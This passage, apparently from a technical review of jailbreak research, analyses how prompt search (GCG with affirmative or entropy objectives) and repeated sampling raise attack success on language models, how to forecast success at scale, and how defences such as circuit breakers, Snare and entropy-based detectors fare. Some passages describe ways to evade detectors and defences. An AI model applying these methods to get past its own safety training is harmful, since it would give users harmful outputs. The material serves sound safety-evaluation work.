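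Beyer and colleagues found that the least computation needed to match the harm level of the standard attack, which uses a long search and a single greedy response, came from searching for fewer steps and then drawing 100 to 200 responses. This cut computation by up to a factor of 100, because drawing 200 responses takes about as much computation as two GCG steps, or less than 1% of a 250-step run. For higher levels of harm, the best number of responses was near 500, the most they tried, so the true optimum may be higher. At equal computation, drawing more responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

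An evaluator will probably save less compute than this. Beyer and colleagues ran each search in full, stored every intermediate prompt, sampled responses to them and then worked out which split between searching and sampling would have used the least compute. Someone running an attack for the first time doesn't know when to stop searching. The compute curves also assume that further search never makes a prompt worse, and Beyer and colleagues note that later experiments contradicted this in some cases.

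One experiment compared three schedules for drawing a fixed number of responses: all from the final prompt, spread evenly over all rounds, or spread over a block of rounds at the end. Averaged over models and attacks, the schedules differed little, and all three did far better than a single greedy response. Drawing every response from the final prompt makes full use of the search, but spreading them out avoids relying on one prompt that may not work.

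A second reason may be that most of the searches barely improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues drew 50 responses to the prompt from each step and compared its success rate with the first prompt's. Of five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. When the last prompt is no better than the first, it makes little difference which one the responses come from. Some of the success credited to prompt search therefore came from drawing another response at every step.

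### A ranking that depends on the number of responses

The ranking of two models by attack success can change between one sampled response and 50. The table gives Beyer and colleagues' success rates for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. It includes BEAST, a fast search that adds tokens to the prompt, and AutoDAN, which mutates handwritten jailbreak templates.

| Attack | Gemma, 1 response | Llama, 1 response | Gemma, 50 responses | Llama, 50 responses |
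|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Judge-based GCG | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| PAIR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| BEAST | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Under GCG, Gemma appears more robust than the other model with one sampled response but less robust with 50. This is still true after adjusting for the judge's false positives. The adjusted attack success rates are 0.20 for Gemma and 0.25 for the other model with one response, and 0.70 and 0.62 with 50.

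However, the GCG gaps are only 7 and 8 points, measured on 100 requests. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of each gap would be about 6 points, so either gap could be due to chance. The true error may be smaller because both models faced the same requests. The judge-based attack gives firmer evidence: the models tie at one response but are 16 points apart at 50, well over twice the standard error. With BEAST and PAIR the order stays the same, so the order of these two models can reverse but does not always do so.

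Two models can have the same success rate at one response and different rates at 50 because the two rates weigh requests differently. The single-response rate is the average of $p$ over requests, so a few requests with a very high $p$ can account for most of it. At 50 responses, a request with $p = 0.1$ counts for almost as much as one with $p = 0.9$, so the rate depends mainly on how many requests have at least a modest $p$. Beyer and colleagues attribute the change to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severely harmful responses.

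### Why a benchmark average rises more slowly

Suppose a model always answers 10 of a benchmark's 100 requests and never answers the other 90. The average $p$ is 0.1, and the single-prompt formula then gives a 99.5% chance of success over 50 responses. But ASR@50 and ASR@5,000 are both 10%.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real benchmarks. The easy requests break in the first few attempts. Those that remain have a lower average $p$ than the full benchmark, so each further attempt breaks a smaller fraction of them. Because $1-(1-p)^n$ is a concave function of $p$, its average over requests can't exceed its value at the average $p$. The two are equal only when every request has the same $p$ or when $n = 1$.

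As a rule of thumb, $N$ attempts per request are enough to break most requests whose per-attempt success probability $p$ is well above $1/N$, but few of those with $p$ well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with $p$ below $1/N$. How fast it falls as $N$ grows depends on how many very hard requests the benchmark contains.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) makes this relationship exact. It explains why the average failure rate in the Best-of-N data fell as a power law in the number of attempts, which is much slower than exponential, even though the chance of failure on each request fell exponentially, as it must if attempts are independent. The paper proves that if the density across requests of $p$, the per-attempt success probability, behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, then the share of requests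 still unbroken after $N$ attempts falls as $N^{-b}$. It also proves that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies that shape near zero.

The theorem also explains an exception. In the Best-of-N experiments, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average.

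### The Beta law, worked through

A convenient way to describe how $p$ varies is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ piles requests up near $p = 0$.

A request with probability $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over the distribution gives the unbroken share:

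$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The integral is easy because multiplying by $(1-p)^N$ just turns $\beta$ into $\beta+N$. Writing $B$ in terms of the gamma function, $B(\alpha,\beta) = \Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)$, and using the fact that $\Gamma(\beta+N)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)$ approaches $N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$, we get

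$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

So $\beta$ affects only the constant in front, and $\alpha$ sets the rate. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies the unbroken share by $2^{-\alpha}$, however many attempts came before.

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$. The mean is 0.1, and the exact formula simplifies to

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{9}{9+N}$$

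At $N = 50$, the unbroken share is $9/59$, or about 0.15, so ASR@50 is 0.85. If every request had $p = 0.1$, ASR@50 would be 0.99. The table also includes a more uneven benchmark with the same mean, Beta(0.1, 0.9), in which $p$ is very close to 0 for most requests and close to 1 for a few.

| Attempts | Every request at $p = 0.1$ | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
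| 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

All three cases have the same ASR@1, so ASR@1 alone is almost no help in predicting the rest of the curve. Reaching 99% success takes 44 attempts in the first case and 891 in the second.

Beyer and colleagues' results for sampling alone, without a prompt search, allow a rough test of the power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the unbroken share by the same factor, so the rates at 10 and 100 responses predict the rate at 1,000:

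| Model and temperature | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000, predicted | ASR@1,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

That is a good fit for a prediction from two numbers. However, with 100 requests, an error of a few points is within the noise, and other curves of similar shape would also fit.

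### Predicting large-scale risk from a small sample

Drawing thousands of responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator would like to draw a hundred and extrapolate. Putting each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$, the probability of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts, is unreliable for hard requests. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of $p = 0$, so the formula predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, even though the true $p$ may be one in 500.

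Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together. The fit treats a count of zero as what it is, a sign that $p$ is small, and infers from the other requests how small it is likely to be. Their preferred estimator takes only $\hat\alpha$ from the fit and starts from the success rate measured at $m$ attempts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

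They tested the estimator on the 159 HarmBench requests with three ways of generating prompts: the random edits of Best-of-N, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and a reasoning model trained to rewrite requests. They used two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used the estimator to predict ASR@1,000 from a random 100 of those attempts.

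The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Five of the 12 combinations had a true rate above 98%, so predictions for them could not be much too high. Without those five, the mean errors were 2.3 and 17.2 points, so the advantage doesn't come from the easy cases. The largest error was 6 points, for random edits against GPT-4.1-mini, where the true rate was 88.6% and the predicted rate was 82.5%.

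The estimator is less precise when used to predict the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Near the top of the curve, a small error in the success rate corresponds to a large error in the number of attempts.

The fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At the lowest value, making ten times as many attempts leaves 71% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, while at the highest it leaves under 4%. Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ means risk grows rapidly with $N$, but their formula correctly implies that it grows slowly.

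Different values of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of attacks as well as of models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained suffix writer beat random edits on a single attempt, but random edits had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The suffix writer has a fitted mean $p$ of 0.27 and an $\alpha$ of 0.16, so it breaks some requests easily and rarely succeeds on the rest. Random edits have a lower mean $p$, 0.15, but a higher $\alpha$, 0.37. At 1,000 attempts, the true success rates were 75% for the suffix writer and 93% for random edits.

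The same analysis implies that an evaluation usually gains more from adding requests than from adding attempts per request. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Existing benchmarks usually have too few requests for that, so evaluators have to make more attempts on each one.

All of this assumes that attempts on the same request are independent and have the same probability of success $p$. The experiments satisfy this assumption because each attempt is a fresh run of the whole pipeline. A search such as GCG violates it, since each prompt builds on the last and $p$ changes during the search. A service that blocks users after a string of refused requests would also violate it.

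The Beta shape is an assumption too. It passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 1 for a single Beta distribution to fit well. The predictions were still fairly accurate in those cases.

A small sample can't show whether some requests never break. Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests has $p = 0$, so the curve levels off at $1-\pi$. One hundred failures can't distinguish $p = 0$ from $p = 0.00001$, although a request with $p = 0.00001$ would almost certainly break within a million attempts.

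### From polynomial to exponential growth

A power law is slow because some requests always remain with a still smaller $p$. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) find that the unbroken share falls exponentially when an attack is strong enough to leave no requests with arbitrarily small $p$.

Their argument works with the probability $P = 1-p$ that a response is safe, which varies with the request and any other hidden circumstances. They make two assumptions about it. First, $P$ has a largest possible value, written $e^{-\hat\mu}$ with $\hat\mu \ge 0$. Second, the share of cases within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that maximum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\hat\nu}$ for small $\varepsilon$. As before, attempts on the same case must be independent. The unbroken share for large $N$ is then

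$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \sim \hat c\;\Gamma(\hat\nu+1)\,e^{-\hat\mu N}N^{-\hat\nu}$$

where $\hat c$ is the constant of proportionality. If some cases come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, the maximum is 1, $\hat\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest case has some minimum chance of harm, $\hat\mu$ is positive, and the exponential factor takes over at around $N = 1/\hat\mu$.

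In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, if an attack multiplies every request's probability of a safe response by 0.99, every request has a $p$ of at least 0.01, and the unbroken share after $N$ attempts falls from $9/(9+N)$ to $0.99^N \times 9/(9+N)$. The share is 9% instead of 15% after 50 attempts, and about 0.01% instead of 1.8% after 500.

Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests carrying GCG or AutoDAN prompts, on Llama and OLMo models with Mistral-7B as the judge. The plain requests followed a power law, and the adversarial prompts often produced the faster decline. The outcome depended on the strength of both the attack and the target. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, while a much stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the same main trends for models from 3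 to 70 billion parameters and on two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

The paper also builds a physical model in which the two assumptions hold, based on spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered interactions. A response is a string of two-valued tokens, each string has an energy, and low-energy strings gather in clusters, some of which count as unsafe. An adversarial prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the sampling towards the unsafe clusters. A short prompt is a weak field and gives a power law, while a long one is a strong field and gives the exponential. This shows that a simple system can produce both regimes from one mechanism. The statistical theorem doesn't depend on this model, which is weak evidence about language models because their tokens have tens of thousands of values and their text doesn't come from an energy function of this kind.

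Biroli's more mundane explanation for the exponential is that benchmarks are finite. Every list of requests has a hardest one, and once $N$ is well beyond $1/p$ for that request, all the others have broken and the rest of the curve is its exponential decline. In the Beta(1, 9) example, the hardest of 100 requests typically has a $p$ of about 1 in 900, so the curve would bend at around 900 attempts even though the underlying distribution has no minimum. With 400 requests, it would bend at around 3,600.

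Adding requests can distinguish the two explanations. As the list grows, the bend should stay in place if the attack leaves every request with a minimum chance of harm, but move right if the bend comes from the hardest request. Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests, took random subsets of different sizes, and found that the bend moved right as the subsets grew. But the attack added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and Biroli says the accompanying theory doesn't cover iterative attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN. Halder and colleagues' main observation, that stronger attacks bring on the exponential sooner, doesn't distinguish the explanations. Both predict it, because a stronger attack raises $p$ for every request, including the hardest.

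Biroli also disputes the power law, proposing that the logarithm of a request's average $p$ roughly follows a bell curve across requests. That distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta, so the exponent rises with $N$ instead of staying fixed. In the data it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Fitted on up to 100 noisy versions of each request and extrapolated to 10,000, Biroli's law predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen2.5 models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta law. Biroli's law also predicted better under a stricter judge.

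The difference between the two laws is small for most purposes. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate until the share of requests still unbroken fell below one in a thousand, or less than half a request on a benchmark of 400. Below that point, an evaluator reporting ASR@N would round both predictions to 100%.

Power-law forecasts are likely to be too low, because a rising exponent and an exponential bend both make the true success rate higher than a fixed power law predicts. Hughes and colleagues forecast text success rates at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with a mean error of 4.4 points, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high rates. Feng and colleagues also report more underestimates than overestimates. Unless some requests are unbreakable, such a forecast is better read as closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

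### Do these laws hold for label-free search?

Nobody has tested any of these laws on prompts found by a label-free objective. Feng and colleagues used random edits and trained prompt writers, Biroli used noise and some random edits, and Halder and colleagues used GCG and AutoDAN, which normally aim for an affirmative response. Beyer and colleagues report the entropy objective's success at one response and at 50, but they don't fit a curve. Those two numbers are enough to solve for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but testing whether a Beta distribution fits would require more data.

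Part of the theory still applies. Once an entropy search has settled on a prompt for each request, further responses to that prompt are independent and each request has a fixed $p$, so the formula for a single prompt holds, as does the theorem connecting hard requests to the rate of growth. How $p$ varies across requests after the search is unknown. If the search gives nearly every request at least a small chance of a harmful answer, success should rise quickly with more samples. If it works well on some requests and does nothing for others, the curve will flatten early, as it did for the trained suffix writer. Counting the harmful responses among 100 for each optimised prompt would largely show which is the case, and would take about as much compute as one GCG step per request, plus the judging.

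The laws also don't describe what happens during the search, when $p$ changes from step to step. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead plots success against the attacker's total computation for optimisation, self-refinement, sampling and genetic methods. The fitted curves rise quickly and then level off exponentially, and prompt-rewriting methods achieved more success than optimisation methods with the same computation. A comparison of this kind would suit the entropy objective, because its main advantage is how much it achieves in the first few steps.

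## The entropy objective tested against the affirmative-response objective

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG with each objective against four open-weight models. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B have only their developers' ordinary safety training. The other two models have an added defence. One is a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and the other is the Llama 2 7B, often called deeply aligned, that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings. Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 requests in the HarmBench benchmark, sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, and counted a response as harmful if the StrongREJECT judge scored it above 0.5.

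| Model | Search steps | ASR@1, affirmative | ASR@1, entropy | ASR@50, affirmative | ASR@50, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 250 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
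| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 250 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 250 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With 50 responses, the entropy objective has a higher success rate than the affirmative objective after five steps on both undefended models, by 12 and 18 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the affirmative search's success rate at that point is 46%, the same as for 50 responses to the unmodified requests. This fits the explanation that an entropy search can work with openings the model already uses, while an affirmative search first has to make a very unlikely phrase likely.

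By 250 steps, the affirmative search has caught up, with an average ASR@50 of 0.57 across the four models, compared with 0.56 for entropy. With one response, the entropy objective scores lower on every model.

Most of these gaps are small for a test on 100 requests. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of a gap would be about 5 to 7 points on the undefended models. Only two gaps on those models exceed twice their standard error: the entropy objective's early lead on Llama 3.1 8B and its deficit on Gemma with one response after 250 steps. At 250 steps and 50 responses, which objective scores higher could be due to chance on any of the four models.

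Beyer and colleagues also report lower affirmative-response results elsewhere in the same paper. There, GCG's ASR@50 is 0.73 on Gemma, 0.65 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.37 on the deeply aligned Llama 2, each 14 or 15 percentage points lower than in this comparison. A separate run or a different sampling schedule might explain the difference. If the lower figures are used, the entropy objective does better on three of the four models, so the near tie at 250 steps is less certain than it looks in the table.

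### Rarer harm, spread over more requests

The effect of the entropy search is clearest for Gemma. After 250 steps, a single response was harmful 6% of the time, compared with 7% without any search. But sampling 50 responses per optimised prompt produced at least one harmful response for 79 of the 100 requests, while sampling 100 responses per unmodified request did so for only 32.

The search spread harmful responses over more requests without making them more common overall. Without a search, a few easy requests accounted for most of the harmful responses, and the rest almost never produced one. After the search, most requests had a small chance of producing one, and 50 attempts were usually enough to find it.

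A Beta distribution fitted to each objective's two success rates shows the same difference. On Gemma after 250 steps, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 for the entropy objective and 0.67 for the affirmative objective. On Llama 3.1 8B, the values are about 0.45 and 0.3. On both models, success grows faster with further samples under the entropy objective. The fitted curves for Gemma cross at about 200 responses, when both objectives have broken around 95% of the requests. The crossing point is only a rough estimate, since an error of a few percentage points in either success rate would move it a long way.

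The sampling temperature probably worked against the entropy objective. The loss uses the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but sampling at 0.7 makes the most likely opening even more likely. In the earlier worked example, sampling at 0.7 would raise the probability of the refusing opening after the search from 0.55 to 0.68, and lower the chance of a harmful response in 50 samples from 90% to 80%.

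Because the entropy objective is faster at the start and the affirmative objective keeps improving, Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching later, but they report no test of this. The two gains may not combine, since the affirmative loss rewards concentrating probability on one opening, which would undo the spread created by the entropy search. The entropy search also does little to raise the probability of tokens the model almost never uses, so a phrase such as "Sure, here is" might be nearly as hard to reach after that search as before it.

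### What the responses look like

The two objectives also produce differently worded answers. Beyer and colleagues show three requests for which both searches got responses that the judge scored above 0.9, and set these beside the same model's answers to similar but harmless requests. The responses from the affirmative objective repeat the target phrase almost word for word, while those from the entropy objective begin much as the harmless answers do. For example, when asked for a violent description under the entropy objective, Gemma opened by setting a scene, as it would in ordinary fiction.

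They also measured this across many responses by comparing the first words of harmful answers with those of the unattacked model's answers to harmless requests. The distributions were closer under the entropy objective. This result partly follows from the choice of measure, because an affirmative search is designed to force a particular first word. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest of the answer is more natural.

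The wording of the answers matters to an evaluator because it shows what a failure would look like in practice. A filter that looks for the usual compliant phrases would catch many answers found by the affirmative search but miss those that start like any other reply.

In one of the three examples, HarmBench mistakenly pairs a request for a romance scam script with a target phrase for a technical support scam script. The affirmative search produced a technical support scam. The entropy search uses no target phrase, so the mistake could not affect it, and its response was about the romance scam. The wrong answer still scored above 0.9 for harm, so an evaluator relying on that score would have recorded a successful attack even though the model had not answered the request.

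A drawback of the entropy objective is that it produces a larger share of weak answers late in the search. These answers don't count towards ASR@50, but they use up samples, and someone looking for the harmful answer has to read past them.

### Two defended models

Circuit breakers resisted both objectives well. After 250 steps and 50 responses, the entropy search had broken 7 requests in 100 and the affirmative search 11. Sampling 1,000 responses to the unmodified requests did about as well, breaking 9 at a temperature of 0.7 and 13 at 1. Since 250 steps of GCG take about as much computation as 23,000 responses, neither search was worth the computation on this model.

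A likely reason is that circuit breakers act on the internal representations behind harmful output, wherever in the response they arise. A varied opening can get past a refusal that depends on the first few words, but it does not disable this mechanism. Geisler and colleagues' judge-based attack, however, broke the same kind of defence half the time.

Attacks using either objective succeeded against the deeply aligned Llama 2. To train it, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions and paired each with a refusal from the original model and a harmful response from a copy whose safety training they had removed. Half of the time, the model was trained to refuse from the start, and otherwise to switch to the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful response. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers.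 Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In its developers' own tests, the defence cut GCG's success rate on the AdvBench benchmark from 65.6% to 19.0%. The success rate of an attack that tries many sampling settings without changing the prompt fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on the benchmark the attack's inventors had used.

Beyer and colleagues found that sampling and prompt search each achieve little alone against this model, but are much more effective together. Without search, sampling 1,000 responses per request succeeded on 9% of requests. After 250 steps of search, a single response succeeded 4% of the time under the affirmative objective and 1% under the entropy objective. Sampling 50 responses to the optimised prompts succeeded on more than half of the requests under either objective.

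The table gives little support to Beyer and colleagues' conjecture that the model can recover only from familiar affirmative answers. If that were the main reason, the affirmative search should do clearly worse, because it produces openings much closer to those covered in training. But it reached 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the entropy search. A simpler explanation is that the model usually recovers but sometimes doesn't, and 50 draws are enough to find the exceptions. One way to decide between the two explanations would be to begin responses with familiar and unfamiliar compliant openings and compare how often the model recovers from each.

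The table also cannot show how much protection the extra training gave, because it has no results for Llama 2 without that training. If attacks on the original model would have succeeded for nearly every request, an attack success rate of 0.55 could still be a considerable improvement.

### A defence trained on the affirmative loss

Some defences use the affirmative loss in their own training. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to draw an attacker's search towards 100 rare "trap" tokens. If a suffix containing these tokens succeeds, the tokens identify it as an attack.

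The training has four parts, all of which use the affirmative loss. The first makes a suffix with a trap token score better than the same suffix without one, and the second makes the gradient favour trap tokens as replacements. The third stops the loss on these suffixes from falling far enough for the attack to work. The fourth makes a harmless reply without a refusal more likely than the affirmative target, so an attacker who stops once refusals disappear will stop too early.

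With the defence, 8.3% of attempts across five suffix attacks and three models succeeded, down from 53% without it. Most of the successful prompts contained enough trap tokens to trace, so only 1% of attempts both succeeded and escaped tracing. Tracing was less reliable against GCG, catching 4 of 9 successful prompts.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers avoided some or all of the trap tokens, added a penalty for using them, or extended the search to 4,000 steps. None succeeded against Qwen-2.5-7B. But they all still minimised the affirmative loss, which the defence had reshaped. An entropy search would rank the same suffixes differently, and the training was not designed to make trap tokens score well under the entropy objective.

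Du and colleagues argue that the affirmative loss captures a weakness common to all such attacks, which is that some inputs make harmful completions very likely. The Gemma results are a counterexample, because the entropy search succeeded on most requests even though a single response was no more likely to be harmful than before.

Some of Snare's protection might still carry over to an entropy search. Snare reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, and of PAIR from 17% to 6%, though neither attack follows the gradient that the traps distort. It is not yet known whether Snare also protects against an entropy search with 50 responses per prompt, but testing this would take little work because the search needs only a different loss function.

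### Detectors that read entropy

Another kind of defence tries to detect attacks as they arrive, without changing the model. Several detectors use entropy or a related measure, but most compute it in a different place from the entropy objective, and none appears to have been tested on prompts found with that objective.

These detectors are usually rated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks.

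The closest match is the detector in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025). It puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt, rescales the model's logits with a temperature, and flags the prompt if the probability of the most likely first response token falls below a threshold. It needs no extra forward pass because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

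The search objective matters to a detector. Without the added instruction, the AUROC for prompts from AutoDAN, which searches with the affirmative objective, was 0.89 on Llama-2-7B but 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. On the Vicuna models, the attack made the first token more certain than it was for harmless prompts, as expected from a search that raises the probability of a single opening. With the instruction, the AUROC rose to 0.96, 0.80 and 0.94, respectively.

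An entropy search lowers the model's confidence, and this detector flags low confidence, so the search's prompts should be easier to catch than those from an affirmative-response search. They should also be harder to disguise, because evading the detector means raising confidence, which conflicts with the entropy objective. The affirmative-response objective avoids this conflict because raising the probability of one opening also raises confidence. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG with that objective and full knowledge of the detector on Vicuna-7B, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than chance.

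The conflict weakens the attack but does not prevent it. Suppose the detector flags any prompt whose top token has a probability below 0.9. In the worked example, an attacker could keep the refusing token at 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other three. One response would be harmful 1% of the time, and 50 responses would include a harmful one 39% of the time, compared with 90% for the unrestricted search and 14% with no search. A strict threshold would also flag harmless prompts, such as requests for a poem or a story, because the response can reasonably begin in many ways.

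*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related detector that uses the output probabilities of the first few response tokens. The entropy objective directly alters the probabilities for the first token, so this detector would also be sensible to test.

Other detectors measure entropy while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point where the entropy of the model's next-token predictions rises and stays high, which suggests that an adversarial suffix has begun. They take the typical level and spread of the entropy from the developer's fixed system prompt, express the entropy at each user token as a standardised deviation $Z_t$ from that level, and keep a running total:

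$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

A brief spike raises $W_t$ only temporarily, but a lasting rise accumulates until $W_t$ crosses a threshold and triggers the alarm. The test set had 1,012 prompts from five attack families, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to be about as unpredictable overall. On Llama-2-7B the AUROC was 0.88. About 80% of the alarms fell inside the adversarial suffix, and the rest were on harmless prompts.

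The entropy objective raises entropy at one position, after the prompt has ended, and puts no direct pressure on the entropy within the prompt. Whether the detector would flag the prompt probably depends more on the search method than on the objective. GCG tends to produce gibberish with either objective, and gibberish makes the next token hard to predict. The result of a five-step search may be harder to detect, since each step swaps a single token and most of the starting suffix remains. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers could also design suffixes to keep the shift in entropy small.

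Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, instead convert the model's internal state at a middle layer into a distribution over next tokens, as if that layer were the final one, and track how the entropy changes from one prompt token to the next. The trend in entropy separated harmful requests from everyday ones, while the average level was an unreliable signal. The best measure was the share of steps on which the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 on Gemma-7b.

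Nikolenko and colleagues study jailbreak detection, but their harmful prompts were plain requests from standard benchmarks that had not been produced by adversarial search, and they did not check whether any model answered them. When they replaced the everyday prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the AUROC fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The measure seems to pick up how a request is phrased more than whether it is harmful, which makes it a poor guide to how a middle-layer detector would treat a prompt optimised for first-token entropy. They leave attacks designed to evade detection to future work.

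### Replication, larger models and reasoning models

All the direct evidence on the entropy objective comes from one paper, which tested it with one search method on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, built on releases from 2023 to 2025. Beyer and colleagues say that limited resources kept them to models of this size and that tests on larger models and other model families would be valuable. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a replication on the original models.

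A replication would have to control implementation details that can matter more than the choice of objective. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the same group in Munich, includes twelve attacks but does not list the entropy objective among them. It reports that correcting only the handling of tokens raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and algorithm. By comparison, the two objectives differ by at most 8 points at 250 steps and 50 responses.

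One of the faults they corrected was in how earlier tools checked suffixes. GCG edits a sequence of tokens, but a user of a hosted model can send only text, which the software then splits into tokens again. If the end of the request and the start of the suffix merge into a single token, the model receives a different sequence from the one the search scored. Earlier tools missed these merges because they checked the suffix by itself. In 3,000 runs of GCG, checking the whole conversation ruled out about 2% more candidates, and 94% of the runs contained at least one such candidate.

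The entropy objective has a more basic problem with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The first token they generate begins the reasoning, perhaps hundreds or thousands of tokens before the model decides whether to comply, so varying it may have little effect on the decision. An attacker could instead maximise the entropy of the first token of the final answer, but that depends on the preceding reasoning. The search would have to generate a chain of thought for every candidate prompt, and probably several to get a stable average. The objective would then lose one of its main advantages, that it can be computed in a single pass over the prompt.

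## Other search signals that need no harmfulness judgements

The entropy objective covers only the first token and rewards variety even if the model keeps refusing. Other search signals avoid one of these limits without rating how harmful a response is, though most need some other kind of supervision.

### Entropy at later tokens in models that read images

Beyer and colleagues gained nothing by raising entropy beyond the first token of a text model's response. Doing so has worked better on vision-language models, where an attacker can keep the text of a request as it is and use gradients to make small changes to an image's pixels.

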